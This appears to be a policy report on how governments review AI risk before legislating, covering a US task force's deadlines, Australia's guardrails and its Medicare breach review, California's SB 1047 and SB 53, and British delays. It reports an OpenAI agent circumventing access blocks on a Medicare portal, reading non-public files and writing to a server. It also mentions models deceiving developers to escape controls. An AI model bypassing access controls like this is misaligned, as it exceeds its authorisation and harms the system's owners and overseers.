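The better-supported end date for the Force's 120 days is 12 February 2027, counted from the 15 October meeting at which it adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). According to the White House, as relayed by CNA, that meeting formally established the group for 120 days. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the Force would finish its report within 120 days, which would mean 1 February 2027 if counted from that day. But Trump's own post set no timeline, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes.

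The date isn't firm, because the charter reportedly allows the administration to extend the Force's work if needed or to hand its functions to an agency. By early December the White House appeared to have announced neither an extension nor any interim findings.

The table lists the Force's deadline alongside the others that Washington has set itself or agreed with the companies. For the two executive orders and the Force, the dates are counted from the day each began.

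| Due | What | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2026 | Classified tests and a voluntary framework for frontier models | Federal agencies, under the June order |
| 28 November 2026 | A proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" | The executive branch, under an order of 29 September |
| 31 December 2026 | Internal teams, external auditors, and an announced process for internal controls | The six companies, under the accord |
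| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards, and a first review by board committees | The six companies, under the accord |
| 12 February 2027 | Report on risks and on the federal role | The Super Intelligence Force |

The companies' dates fall just before the Force's own. If its members want to know whether self-regulation works, they can see which companies hired auditors and set standards on time, but they will have almost no evidence on whether the audits find anything.

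The report's arrival also does not guarantee a public decision. It goes to Trump and Wiles, who seem to have no reported duty to publish it or to respond by a given date. People outside the White House may know that the report was due on 12 February but not what was in it.

### Has the Force already made up its mind?

Washington has almost certainly already made up its mind on some questions. Before the first meeting, Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would make the dangers easier to address. Anyone who accepts this has already rejected a pause, or at least one that China doesn't join. El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. David Sacks, who is leading the risk study, reportedly persuaded Trump to postpone an order that had no compulsory requirements for developers.

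The charter's warning about excessive regulation is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Any competent review should ask what burdens a rule would impose, and this one must also report on the risks of AI. A charter that told the Force which answer to reach would be more worrying, but this one seems not to have done so on incident reporting. Clayton also said the Force would look at what Congress could do, and Trump signed an accord that mentions later legislation. So the review may be open on whether companies must report their accidents. But the president has already decided against a compulsory licence or a pause, so Washington isn't deferring a decision on either.

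Clayton's preferred model is finance, where he says the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out ways to manage risk in dialogue with industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may let AI companies create a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. In finance, American law requires most securities brokers to belong to such an organisation, and the SEC supervises it and can impose rules of its own. Banks and brokers therefore negotiate knowing that the regulator can act without their agreement. An AI body that relied on dialogue without similar legal powers behind it would be much weaker.

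The Force is easier to justify as a way of coordinating government. Under the June order, the Treasury, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Commerce and several White House offices all have a part in handling frontier models. Frazier and Rozenshtein complained in May that the administration had no reliable process for settling disagreements between them, so policy could depend on whoever had last spoken to the president. They also argued that without settled rules, the government would get access to models through back channels and on improvised terms. A single group with a chairman and regular meetings could help with both problems, even if its report adds little.

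The Justice Department has already set up its own task force to act as its main contact with the Force and to stop prosecutors from working at cross purposes. It did so in a memorandum of 13 October, according to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a note by the law firm Bracewell. It helps to decide who will respond before an incident happens, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network.

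This is a reason to have the Force, but not to wait for its report. Officials can share incident reports while Congress debates a law, and a legal duty to report would probably give them more to share.

### What the review holds up in Congress

Congress can legislate without the Force's permission. Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November elections and will take control in January, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But in practice most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

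The Force therefore matters to Congress mainly because it could influence Trump and his party. A recommendation for compulsory incident reporting would make it easier for Republicans to vote for such a requirement and for the president to sign it. Until the report arrives, reluctant members can cite it as a reason to wait. This wait may do little harm, because the new Congress will have sat for less than six weeks by 12 February and would be unlikely to pass a major AI law so quickly. An extension of several months would be harder to justify.

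Congress has its own delays, and the disputes behind them do not depend on what the Force finds. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had drafted with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Members also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws, and WPXI reports no clear consensus on which proposals could make it into a final bill.

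### What it does not hold up in the states

State laws remain in force during the review, including California's law on frontier developers, which followed a report by an expert group. Most state legislatures open their sessions in January, when the Force will still be writing. Democrats also took full control of six more states in November, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

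While it waits, the federal government has been challenging state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against varying state laws, which the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling. The administration has gone to court. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law isn't about frontier models, but a federal victory could encourage challenges to laws that are. The department's new AI task force will coordinate such civil litigation.

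Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill from early June that would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden certain state AI laws. If Congress or the courts removed state rules before federal rules existed, developers could have fewer legal duties at the end of the review than at the start. Trahan's rewritten bill would avoid this by overriding only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

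## When has a review of AI risk ended in binding commitments?

The clearest case is California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI in September 2024, asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed a different bill that now binds developers. Australia has tried twice. Ministers first spent two and a half years on mandatory rules, then dropped them. The second attempt began in September 2026, after an OpenAI agent had got into a government website. Within seven weeks the prime minister had promised a regulator, penalties and a law, but by late November the attempt had produced no formal measure or change in the law.

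### Australia's first attempt, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 Australia's industry department opened a consultation called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which drew about 500 submissions. The government concluded in January 2024 that existing laws probably did too little to prevent AI from causing harm, and it appointed a temporary group of experts to advise on what to add to them.

The department published ten proposed "mandatory guardrails" that September. Companies that built or deployed AI in high-risk settings would have had to manage the risks, test their systems, keep records, allow a person to intervene and show that they had complied. The guardrails would also have applied to general-purpose models, including those built by frontier developers. The paper set out three ways to turn the guardrails into law: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that other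 laws would draw on, or passing a single AI Act. Ministers had not chosen one by the election of May 2025.

Labor won that election, but Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, in the reshuffle. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the process "evaporated" at that point. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. The 2023 consultation had already asked much the same question. In October a Treasury report found that consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI.

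The National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the guardrails. The government said it could adapt existing laws to deal with the risks of AI instead. The plan focused on investment and building up Australia's AI industry, alongside a new AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million over four years. Fraser complains that ministers abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation" and never acknowledged that this contradicted their earlier finding. It is hard to say whether the change of minister, the Productivity Commission's advice or the wish for investment mattered most.

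Australian ministers had asked the public whether existing laws were adequate and had accepted that they weren't. A government can reasonably change its mind about needing a new law, and the country's privacy and consumer laws do cover some of what the guardrails would have required. But if ministers later thought they had been mistaken, they could have explained which part of the evidence had misled them.

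The government kept this position into 2026. In February, according to Fraser, ministers scrapped a planned permanent body of AI experts after the government had spent 15 months and A$200,000 on convening it. In April they replied to a Senate committee that had called for a dedicated AI law in November 2024. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) again described existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

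### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. It visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site blocked access to some of the information, but the agent got around the blocks. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

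The direct harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the portal "non-sensitive". Ministers were angrier about how they had found out. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier. The agency that runs the portal then took another five days to alert the government's cybersecurity centre.

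OpenAI apologised, but no law had clearly required it to notify anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to notify, and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

Albanese announced the breach and a rapid review on 24 September. The *Terms of Reference* from his department, PM&C, set out quite specific questions. Officials were to advise on what AI companies should report, at what threshold and to whom, and on whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. The terms set no reporting date, and the review was not independent because PM&C led it, with help from the security agencies and from Services Australia, which ran the breached portal. Even so, the government published the recommendations on 10 November and accepted all 18 the same day.

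### What the 18 recommendations commit the government to

Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes several of the recommendations. This is softer than Albanese's description to reporters, which was that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". The table sorts the most widely reported recommendations by how much they require.

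| Subject | What the recommendation asks for | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI incidents (no. 3) | Consider compulsory, time-limited reporting, including of behaviour that the developer did not intend | Consider |
| Near misses (no. 4) | Explore ways to encourage prompt reports, such as legal protection for those who disclose | Explore |
| Criminal law (no. 8) | Consider options, including penalties for "egregious" non-compliance and a "failure to prevent" offence | Consider |
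| AI Safety Institute | Consider what capacity it needs to research and evaluate models | Consider |
| National crisis plans | Consider how AI affects the hazards they cover, and report proposed changes by the end of 2026 | Consider, with a deadline |
| Frontier companies | Encourage them to do research, training and safety work in Australia | Action, with no set result |
| The government's own systems | Train staff, strengthen basic defences and put fewer systems within reach of the internet | Action |

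The firmest recommendations concern the government's own computers, while those that might bind companies call only for officials to consider or explore measures. Ministers could therefore carry out recommendation 3 in full by considering compulsory reporting and then rejecting it.

Some press reports missed this difference. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, listed the creation of a criminal offence among the accepted recommendations. But recommendation 8 asks the attorney-general's department and other agencies to examine such an offence as one option. The offence would apply where a company's model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

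The government has published the recommendations but not the report behind them. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That is plausible for a report on weaknesses in government networks. But Marles also cited the report as evidence that Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections", and nobody outside government can check whether it supports that claim. Outsiders also can't see why the reviewers used the word "consider" for the measures that would affect companies. They may have thought the evidence was weak, or that ministers should decide.

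### The promises that ministers added

On 10 November, ministers promised more than the published recommendations required. Albanese said he would set up an AI safety regulator with power to "enforce significant penalties", and that a bill in 2027 would include mandatory protections.

*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six planned duties on AI companies. They would have to keep their models secure at every stage of development and use, identify and manage serious risks, notify the government of incidents, allow independent assessment, publish their safety frameworks, and keep up with changing standards. Accounts differ on how settled these duties are. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that companies will have to abide by the safeguards, but Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian report that the government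 would "consider" the six obligations. The regulator and the bill seem to be firm promises, but the exact duties are still open.

In November, the plan also lacked several details that would determine how much the law achieves. Ministers had not said how large the penalties would be or how soon companies would have to report an incident. They had given a year for the bill but no date, and planned more consultation before drafting it, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed law. When the bill appears, readers could check that first, along with whether OpenAI would have had to report the breach in August.

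National AI standards are meant to come before the bill. According to HeadTopics, Albanese said on 10 November that the standards were due by the end of 2026 and would set out how companies must notify the government of incidents. They would not be binding when published, because the government plans to give them legal force through the bill.

That bill will also cover renewable energy for data centres and the use of copyright material to train models, so a dispute over either could hold up the safety rules. Britain's planned AI bill was delayed when ministers decided to broaden it in a similar way. The new regulator will also need staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people who would test models and investigate incidents were "in the plan". The AI Safety Institute is to do the independent assessments, but Fraser had earlier judged it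 too small for the work it already had.

Work on this legislation began before the rapid review. The government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 when it announced the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). It had created an Office of AI in July to oversee the national standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. The breach and the review probably made the plans tougher and more detailed, but they may not have changed whether Australia would legislate.

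The government can also put some pressure on developers before it has a law. OpenAI and Anthropic both have partners planning very large data centres in Australia, and these need official approval. If planning law allowed it, a condition attached to an approval could bind a company sooner than an Act would. Until there is such a condition or an Act, a company whose agent enters an Australian system can decide whether to tell the government.

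### California's veto and the law that followed

Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them more easily than Australia or Britain can. SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to stop their largest models from causing "critical harms", such as an attack with a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Two years later, Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for his company's agents.

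Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

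On the same day, Newsom announced that outside experts would help the state develop safeguards. The working group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047, which made it hard to accuse Newsom of filling the group with the bill's supporters. He did not promise to sign any particular law once the group reported.

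The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. The report neither endorsed nor opposed a specific bill. It argued that policymakers knew too little about what happened inside AI companies, and favoured more openness about safety practices, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents and third-party assessment. These proposals would produce evidence as well as reduce risk, which partly answers the objection that a government should understand AI before regulating it.

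Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, which covered whistleblowers and a public computing project. In July he drew on the report to add rules on transparency and incidents. The legislature passed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What a year's delay changed

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
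|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write one, follow it and publish it, with some redactions allowed |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
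| Emergency shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Risks from models used in-house | No separate regular report | Summaries to the state's emergency office, normally every three months |
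| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, where there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

Both bills protected employees who reported dangers, but they differed mainly in the duty they placed on developers. SB 1047 would have required a developer to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 requires it to tell the public how it assesses such risks. The duty in SB 53 is weaker, but the state's attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own published safety plan. A company could respond by publishing a vaguer plan, although competitors, journalists and its own staff can see if it does.

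The fines also fell sharply. Under SB 1047, the developer of the smallest covered model could have faced a first fine of up to $10 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The evidence that the working group gathered probably does not explain all of these changes. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet the bill he signed kept the same computing threshold and reserved most of its duties for the richest companies. The group had also favoured third-party assessment, which the new law does not require. Its influence is clearer in the law's rules on publication and incident reports. A simpler explanation for the signature is that the second bill required less of developers. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI did not fight it as it had fought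 SB 1047. If a similar bill had reached Newsom in 2024, he might have signed it without any working group.

The delay brought some improvements. The quarterly summaries give the state some information about the risks from unreleased models that companies use internally. SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But Californians had none of these rules in 2025, when most of SB 1047 would already have applied.

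The Medicare breach shows a limit of SB 53, the law California eventually passed. OpenAI was subject to the Act when its agent entered the portal in June 2026. But apart from the deception clause, the Act's reportable incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic event, and companies report them to California's emergency office. The Act probably doesn't require a company to tell anyone that an agent has read unpublished health statistics in Canberra. Australia's recommendation 3, which refers to "misaligned behaviour", would cover such cases if the government put it into law.

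### Why one attempt failed and two went further

Once California's legislature had passed SB 53, the state constitution gave Newsom only weeks to sign or veto it, and it would have become law if he had done nothing. Nobody in Australia had to make a similar choice about the guardrails, because ministers had published a proposals paper but no bill. They could drop the idea by leaving it out of the next plan.

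Wiener was also a better-protected sponsor than Husic. He held his seat independently of the governor and could bring back a bill after a veto, whereas Husic depended on his prime minister and his party for his post. In 2026 Albanese took charge of the issue himself, so a reshuffle is less likely to end the work, though a change of prime minister could.

The scope of the proposals may have mattered too. The guardrails would have applied to employers, banks, hospitals and many others that used AI in high-risk settings, so they had many potential opponents. SB 53 and the Australian plans of November are aimed mainly at a few developers. By then the largest developers had said they could accept a duty to report incidents, so politicians had less to lose by imposing one.

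The Medicare breach is the most obvious difference between Australia's two attempts, and it surely added urgency. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Reuters that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But California passed SB 53 without a comparable incident, so a government doesn't need one to act. It doesn't need an independent review either, since Australian ministers promised a regulator after officials examined their own response. A long consultation that finds a gap in the law isn't enough to produce a new one, as happened with Australia's guardrails.

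Three attempts can rule out simple claims like these, but they can't show which difference decided the outcome. The attempts differ in their sponsors, scope, timing and institutions, in how the companies responded, and in how worried the public was, and any of these could explain the pattern. The comparison also counts Australia's second attempt as a partial success, and if the 2027 bill fails, California will be the only one of the three to have produced a binding rule.

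Australia's two attempts aren't fully separate cases either. Several of the six duties announced in November, including those on risk management, testing and openness, resemble the abandoned guardrails. Officials had been working on such rules since 2023, which may be one reason ministers could announce a fairly detailed plan less than seven weeks after disclosing the breach. If so, the first consultation contributed to the second attempt, and a government without such earlier work might not be able to move as fast.

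## Why do governments wait?

Ministers who put off a decision often have several reasons, and they may announce only the most presentable. A stated reason is one the government officially gives, while a reported motive is one that journalists, critics or insiders attribute to it.

When Britain delayed AI regulation in February 2025, a government spokesperson said that ministers were refining their proposals and would open a consultation "in due course". City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reports a different motive, that ministers were adjusting to America's deregulatory stance and didn't want to discourage American investment. The article attributes the new timetable to three unnamed Labour sources but gives no source for the motive. Computing relays what two unnamed sources told the Guardian. Some of these sources may be the same people, so the two articles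 may not be independent confirmation.

Neither official explanations nor anonymous accounts from insiders are conclusive. Spokespeople leave out embarrassing reasons, and insiders may want to push a minister to act or to excuse a minister's delay.

### Too little expertise, or too little evidence

A minister may not understand AI well enough to judge a draft rule, a problem that better advice can fix within months. Even a well-briefed minister may be unsure, because experts don't know how dangerous the models will become. Reducing that uncertainty takes research or experience, and some of it may always remain.

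There is some evidence of the first problem in Britain. The Financial Times called Burnham's learning curve on AI "steep", and a Politico journalist described Narayan as the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander", both quoted by The Week. If only one senior minister follows the subject closely, the colleagues who must agree to a bill will struggle to assess it. But the same government owned AISI, so ministers had enough advice available, though they may have been slow to take it.

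The second problem is also real, as AISI admitted in its November letter. AISI's uncertainty matters a great deal for some rules, such as a threshold for pausing dangerous research, but much less for a duty to report that an AI agent has broken into somebody's computer. Burnham also used this letter to argue for international safeguards, so he evidently thought he knew enough to say how developers should behave.

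Waiting for more evidence is justified only if that evidence could change the decision. A minister who is waiting for evidence should be able to say what finding would lead to a bill. British ministers had not said this by early December 2026.

### Scarce parliamentary time

A government can pass only so many bills in a session, because each one needs lawyers to draft it, ministers to steer it and days of debate in both Houses. A new bill therefore usually displaces another. A Labour supporter of regulation, writing in LabourList in 2025, blamed the missing AI bill on "competing priorities". That explanation is charitable to the government, and it is a little more credible coming from someone who wanted the bill, but the article doesn't name the priorities.

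Ministers found time for other bills that touched on AI or on regulation generally, including the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the "regulation for growth" bill. So they ranked the frontier AI bill below these, and a shortage of parliamentary time doesn't explain why. It doesn't explain the missing consultation either. Ministers had promised in January 2025 to hold one "shortly", and a consultation needs no parliamentary time. Officials may have been too busy to run it, but then the government could have said so.

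### Disagreement between departments

In Britain, ministers must agree on a bill collectively before introducing it. A security department might want compulsory testing, for example, while a business department worries about investment and a culture department about copyright. Any of them can delay the bill by withholding agreement.

This is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it in Britain. Breese reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. She describes a tension between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms that AI has already caused, such as a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting. A bill that tried to cover both would be hard to write. But she doesn't identify two departments on opposite sides, and Labour had already settled part of the question in its manifesto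 by limiting its promise to a handful of companies. The evidence is firmer in Washington, where Frazier and Rozenshtein described an administration with no reliable way to settle such disputes.

Burnham's new Cabinet committee offers a way to test this explanation. If disagreement was the main obstacle, a committee chaired by the prime minister should be able to resolve it fairly quickly. If the committee meets for months without deciding on a bill, something else is probably holding ministers back.

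### Tying the bill to copyright

When ministers put two subjects into one bill, the whole bill tends to move at the speed of the more contested one. Combining them can still make sense, because one bill takes up less of the legislature's time than two, and a group that dislikes one half may accept it in exchange for the other.

Britain's case is odd because ministers knew how bitter the copyright dispute was before they decided to include copyright in the AI bill. They had proposed letting AI companies train models on copyrighted material. Computing reported that by February 2025 the Daily Mail and a campaign called "Make It Fair" were fighting the plan, with backing from newspapers and the creative industries. Four months later, ministers delayed the AI bill so that it could cover copyright as well.

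Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't require deciding who owns its training data, so ministers could have brought in a short bill on testing and dealt with copyright separately. They didn't, which suggests that copyright wasn't the only obstacle. By October 2026, Narayan was citing existing copyright law as a reason not to have a bill at all.

### Investment and the United States

AI companies can choose where to put their laboratories and data centres, so a government may fear losing them if it regulates first. A foreign government can add to the pressure by threatening to restrict trade or cooperation. Britain depended on American goodwill for AISI's access to models, as it found when Washington interrupted that access in September 2026.

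Fear of losing investment or offending Washington is the best-reported motive for the delay of February 2025. One of the unnamed sources in Computing said a bill had been ready before Christmas, but ministers were reluctant to introduce it in case it made Britain less attractive for AI. Britain already had some of the world's highest power prices, which deter data centres, and ministers were creating "AI Growth Zones" to make building easier.

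Public events in the same month fit this account. At a summit in Paris, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI that 66 other countries signed, according to City AM. The American vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn governments against deterring innovators. Britain's ambassador in Washington, Peter Mandelson, had drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

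Several companies already submitted their models for testing voluntarily, so the planned requirement might have added little burden. If the fear was reasonable, it was probably more about how the White House would react to a new rule than about the burden on companies.

Investment may not fully explain why governments wait. Steven Farmer, a partner at the law firm Pillsbury, told City AM that businesses want certainty, and that the uncertainty Britain risked creating could itself hold back investment. A postponed bill leaves companies guessing about the rules. California passed a law and Australia promised a regulator, although both had AI investment to lose.

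The companies also became friendlier to regulation during 2026, and some asked for it, but Britain still didn't introduce a bill. This suggests that the companies' reaction was not the main obstacle by then, although the Trump administration's may have been.

### Lobbying

A new rule costs a few companies a lot and benefits everyone else a little, so the companies have more reason to lobby. They also know more about the technology than ministers do. A government may come to rely on them for information and to share their views, even without any improper influence.

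In the clearest AI case, Trump postponed the May 2026 order within hours of reported telephone calls from people in or close to the industry. The timing makes it likely that the calls influenced his decision.

The British evidence is thinner. In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, an opinion article for the left-wing magazine Chartist, Hansen argues that big technology companies spend vast sums to limit regulation and that this spending has shaped British policy. He cites the "Tech Prosperity Deal" that Trump and Starmer signed and government contracts with the American data company Palantir. But he infers influence mainly from how well Labour's policy suits these companies, and ministers who believed that light regulation brings growth would have chosen much the same policy. Records of meetings with the companies would be better evidence, especially if a draft bill had changed soon after one.

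Some groups also lobby for regulation. By the time the LabourList article appeared in 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding regulation. And lobbying can't easily explain why a government delays a rule that the companies say they want, such as a duty to report incidents.

### New ministers and new governments

A new minister has to learn the subject and may want a policy of his own. He also didn't make his predecessor's promises, so breaking them does him less political damage. Australia dropped its guardrails after a change of minister, though that may not have been the only cause.

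In Britain the change of prime minister in July 2026 probably delayed action somewhat, since Burnham had other priorities. But it can't explain the postponements of 2025, which happened under Starmer, who led the party when it made the promise. A change of leader can also speed things up. Burnham took personal charge of AI within about four months of taking office, though the commentator Tom Ough, quoted by The Week, thought it reflected poorly on him "that it has taken this long".

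### The politics of blame

Blame avoidance means choosing policies or procedures because they reduce the blame that falls on the decision-maker. It can work alongside any of the causes above. In the classic account, *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the American political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians usually care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. A politician may therefore reject a policy that would do more good than harm if the people it harms would notice and the people it helps would not.

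The benefits of an AI law may be harder to see than its drawbacks. If the law prevented a cyberattack, nobody would know that the attack would otherwise have happened. But if a company cancelled a data centre and blamed the law, people would know whom to complain about. Ministers would also face blame if they did nothing and a disaster followed, but that blame might come years later and fall on somebody else.

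Christopher Hood, a British political scientist, later sorted the methods of blame avoidance into three groups. Presentational strategies use arguments and publicity to change how people see a problem. Agency strategies move responsibility to someone else, such as a regulator or an independent chair. Policy strategies involve choosing rules and procedures that leave the decision-maker less exposed to blame. A review can combine all three. The minister announces that the government takes the matter seriously, hands the investigation to a chair and puts off the choice that would create losers.

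A review also has an advantage over denying the problem. Kuipers and Brändström, in *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, call denial the most common strategy and the least effective. Elston et al. (2025), drawing partly on Hood, write that a denial fails quickly if the evidence plainly contradicts it, and that people are less likely to believe a government with a record of denials. After several developers had admitted losing control of their agents in 2026, a minister could hardly deny that there was a problem, but he could still say he was looking into it.

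It is less clear that inquiries protect ministers. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) reports experiments with 474 British citizens, which found no support for the idea that appointing an inquiry shifts blame away from the politician who appoints it. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) found that press attention faded no faster after an inquiry was announced than it did without one. Ministers may still appoint inquiries because they believe inquiries protect them.

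### When do British ministers appoint inquiries?

*Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, British Journal of Political Science, 2010) tested whether blame affects the decision to appoint an inquiry. Sulitzeanu-Kenan used newspapers to find 664 issues that had prompted calls for an inquiry in Britain between 1984 and 2003. Only 44 of them (6.6%) led to one.

Inquiries were so rare that he could compare them with a random sample of the other 620 issues instead of studying every refusal in detail. He used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Inquiries made up a far larger share of the combined sample than of all the issues, so he corrected the estimates to match the true rate of 6.6%.

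Coders judged where the blame for each issue lay, using an ordered scale that began with "remote" blame, which fell on private individuals, companies or local authorities. For most of the period, Sulitzeanu-Kenan measured press attention by coverage in two national broadsheets. He also accounted for the government's popularity, the timing of elections, who was prime minister and whether ministers had already refused an inquiry. He found that short-term blame avoidance, press attention and the government's popularity strongly influenced the decision.

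Ministers appoint an inquiry only one time in 15, which suggests that inquiries are not an easy way to bury a problem. Democratic Audit's *If there is a public inquiry into Covid-19* (2020) notes that ministers appointed none after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which killed 270 people. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020) points out that an independent inquiry is dangerous for ministers because it may find that they were at fault. So blame avoidance can lead a minister to refuse an inquiry as well as to appoint one.

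The paper applies to AI only indirectly. It excludes commissions that advise on policy, such as California's working group, and covers only independent inquiries, which Australia's rapid review was not. It also examines whether ministers appoint an inquiry, not whether they use one to put off a law. Hesstvedt and Christiansen (2021) note in *The politics of policy inquiry commissions* that researchers have mostly treated policy commissions as a way to bring in experts and organised interests, a more innocent purpose. Still, if ministers fear independent investigators, they should prefer reviews they control. Britain's AI taskforce reports to the prime minister, and Australia's prime minister gave the Medicare review to his own department, though a wish for speed would explain both choices equally well.

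Academics disagree about why governments hold inquiries. In *Britain's 'favoured response' to crises*, Critch (2023) divides the research on British inquiries into two camps. One takes inquiries at face value, as a way to learn lessons and hold people to account. Critch thinks this camp ignores politicians' wish to protect themselves. The other sees inquiries as serving the state's own interests, but he thinks it oversimplifies how the state uses its power. He also criticises much of the research for relying on single cases and secondary sources.

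### Two explanations for the same statement

The February 2025 delay shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government's stated reason for waiting is honest. If the Guardian's source who spoke of "no hard proposals" was right, ministers really were refining their ideas, as the spokesperson said. If the other source was right, ministers were holding back a finished bill, but the spokesperson could have given the same reason. Both sources could be right if officials had written a text that ministers hadn't accepted.

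What a government does over the following months is better evidence than its statement. The table lists signs that should differ between the two cases, and what Britain had done by early December 2026.

| Sign | If ministers are waiting to learn | If they are waiting to avoid a choice | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would settle the question | They name a finding or an event | They ask for "evidence" in general | Narayan would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements failed, but did not define failure |
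| Public work during the wait | They open consultations and publish drafts | Little appears between statements | AISI kept testing models, but the promised consultation did not appear |
| The reason given | It stays the same until they have dealt with it | A new one replaces it | It moved from refining proposals to adding copyright, then to existing laws |
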